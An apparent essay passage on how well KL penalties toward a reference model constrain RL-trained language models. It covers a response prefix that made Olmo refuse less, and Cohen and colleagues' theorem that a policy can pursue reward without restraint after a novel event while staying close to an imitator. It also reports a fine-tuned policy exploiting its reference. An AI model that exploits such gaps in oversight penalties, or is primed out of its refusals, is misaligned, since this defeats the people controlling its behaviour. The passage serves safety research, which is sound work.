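A small divergence can still be unsafe. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that starting Olmo's responses with "Okay," on the same line as the prompt made it refuse less often and give more harmful answers to unsafe requests. The reference could already produce both the refusals and the harmful answers. Reading the result as an update explains why a small change was enough to bring out the harmful answers, but it doesn't prevent them.

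### The computation behind the distribution

Different networks can calculate the same probability distribution in different ways. A predictor that has learned what successful solutions look like and a planner that searches for high-reward responses could produce the same text on the training prompts but might act very differently on new ones. A policy that matches the tilted optimum is therefore not necessarily still just a predictor.

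The token-swapping experiments suggest that much of the ability was already in the original model, which could complete solutions after receiving a small share of tokens from the trained one. But choosing those tokens is not simple. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the original model solved 13.2 percent of problems when given only the opening "Alright", and 18.4 percent when the trained model also supplied later tokens. Using the original model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7 percent, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the gain.

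Sharpening the original model's distribution did not reproduce the trained model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues approximately sampled whole responses from the original distribution raised to the fourth power, which strongly favours responses that were already likely. On the 2024 competition problems, this gave 9.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10.0 percent for ordinary sampling and 23.1 percent for the trained model. Training must therefore have used information from the reward that was not in the original probabilities.

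The Bayesian reading can account for this, since evidence can favour a response that has low probability under the prior. But it also makes predicting harder to distinguish from planning, because an exact Bayesian update would require some of the same calculations. Sampling the exact tilted policy one token at a time requires the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible continuations, which is a forecast of future reward, much like a planner's value estimate.

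### Closeness to an uncertain imitator

The reference only approximates the people whose behaviour it learned. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an advanced agent close to an imitator may do little to limit it, even if the people being imitated would never act dangerously.

Part of the problem is the order of the two distributions. Training an imitator reduces the KL divergence of people from the imitator, while the penalty limits the divergence of the policy from the imitator. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1 percent to an action people never take, but otherwise matches people. Their divergence from the imitator is then about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a penalty of zero, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

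Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event E, then predicts that people will pursue a given reward almost perfectly. If E has never happened, both programs fit the past data equally well.

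If the change makes each program D bits longer, the imitator gives the reward-seeking predictions a total weight of at least about 2⁻ᴰ. A policy that behaves that way after E therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about D · ln 2 nats. D depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, and it includes a term for the level of reward the policy must reach. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved or how long the policy continues.

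More data helps very slowly. As the imitator observes more events, the simplest event it has not yet seen becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation would make the problem worse. A policy that follows the people 99 percent of the time and pursues reward without restraint the rest of the time has a total variation of at most 0.01 from the people's behaviour. The KL penalty can at least penalize that 1 percent heavily if the reference assigns very low probability to the people doing such things.

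### How much the argument limits the penalty

Whether the theorem matters for a real system depends on the size of D. With a KL budget of 10 nats, it applies only if D is at most about 14 bits, which seems too short to describe both an unusual event and a search for reward. With 172 nats, D could be as large as 248 bits, or 31 bytes. The theorem's budget covers an agent's whole remaining life, while language-model training usually applies the KL penalty to each response separately. The argument therefore matters more for long-running agents with large total budgets than for a chatbot that writes one short reply.

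The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy with low divergence exists, and training might never find it. It concerns an ideal Bayesian reasoner over all programs, which a language model is not. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they describe. They fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B and report that the policy exploited the fact that the reference does not give simple behaviour a very low probability. The results were bad but not catastrophic, so they support part of the mechanism but do not test the extreme outcome.

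Readers raised other objections in a LessWrong discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One argued that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards generalize further, since people can recognize that malaria has been cured even if they would never have taken any of the steps towards the cure. One drawback of closeness, then, is that a policy that does only what people would do cannot use better methods they would not have thought of.

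A commenter suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of the response looks normal, in case a policy can be normal at every token but strange overall. The check adds no protection if it uses an exact divergence and the same reference. A summary is a function of the response, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between responses. The check could help if a separate model predicts summaries of human behaviour more confidently than the reference predicts the text.

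Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the people it imitates would do, instead of spreading probability over actions they might take. A policy that stays close to this imitator avoids anything those people might not do, which is a stricter rule than avoiding what they would not do. The formal guarantees are stronger, but nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues say the tools to test the proposal do not yet exist.
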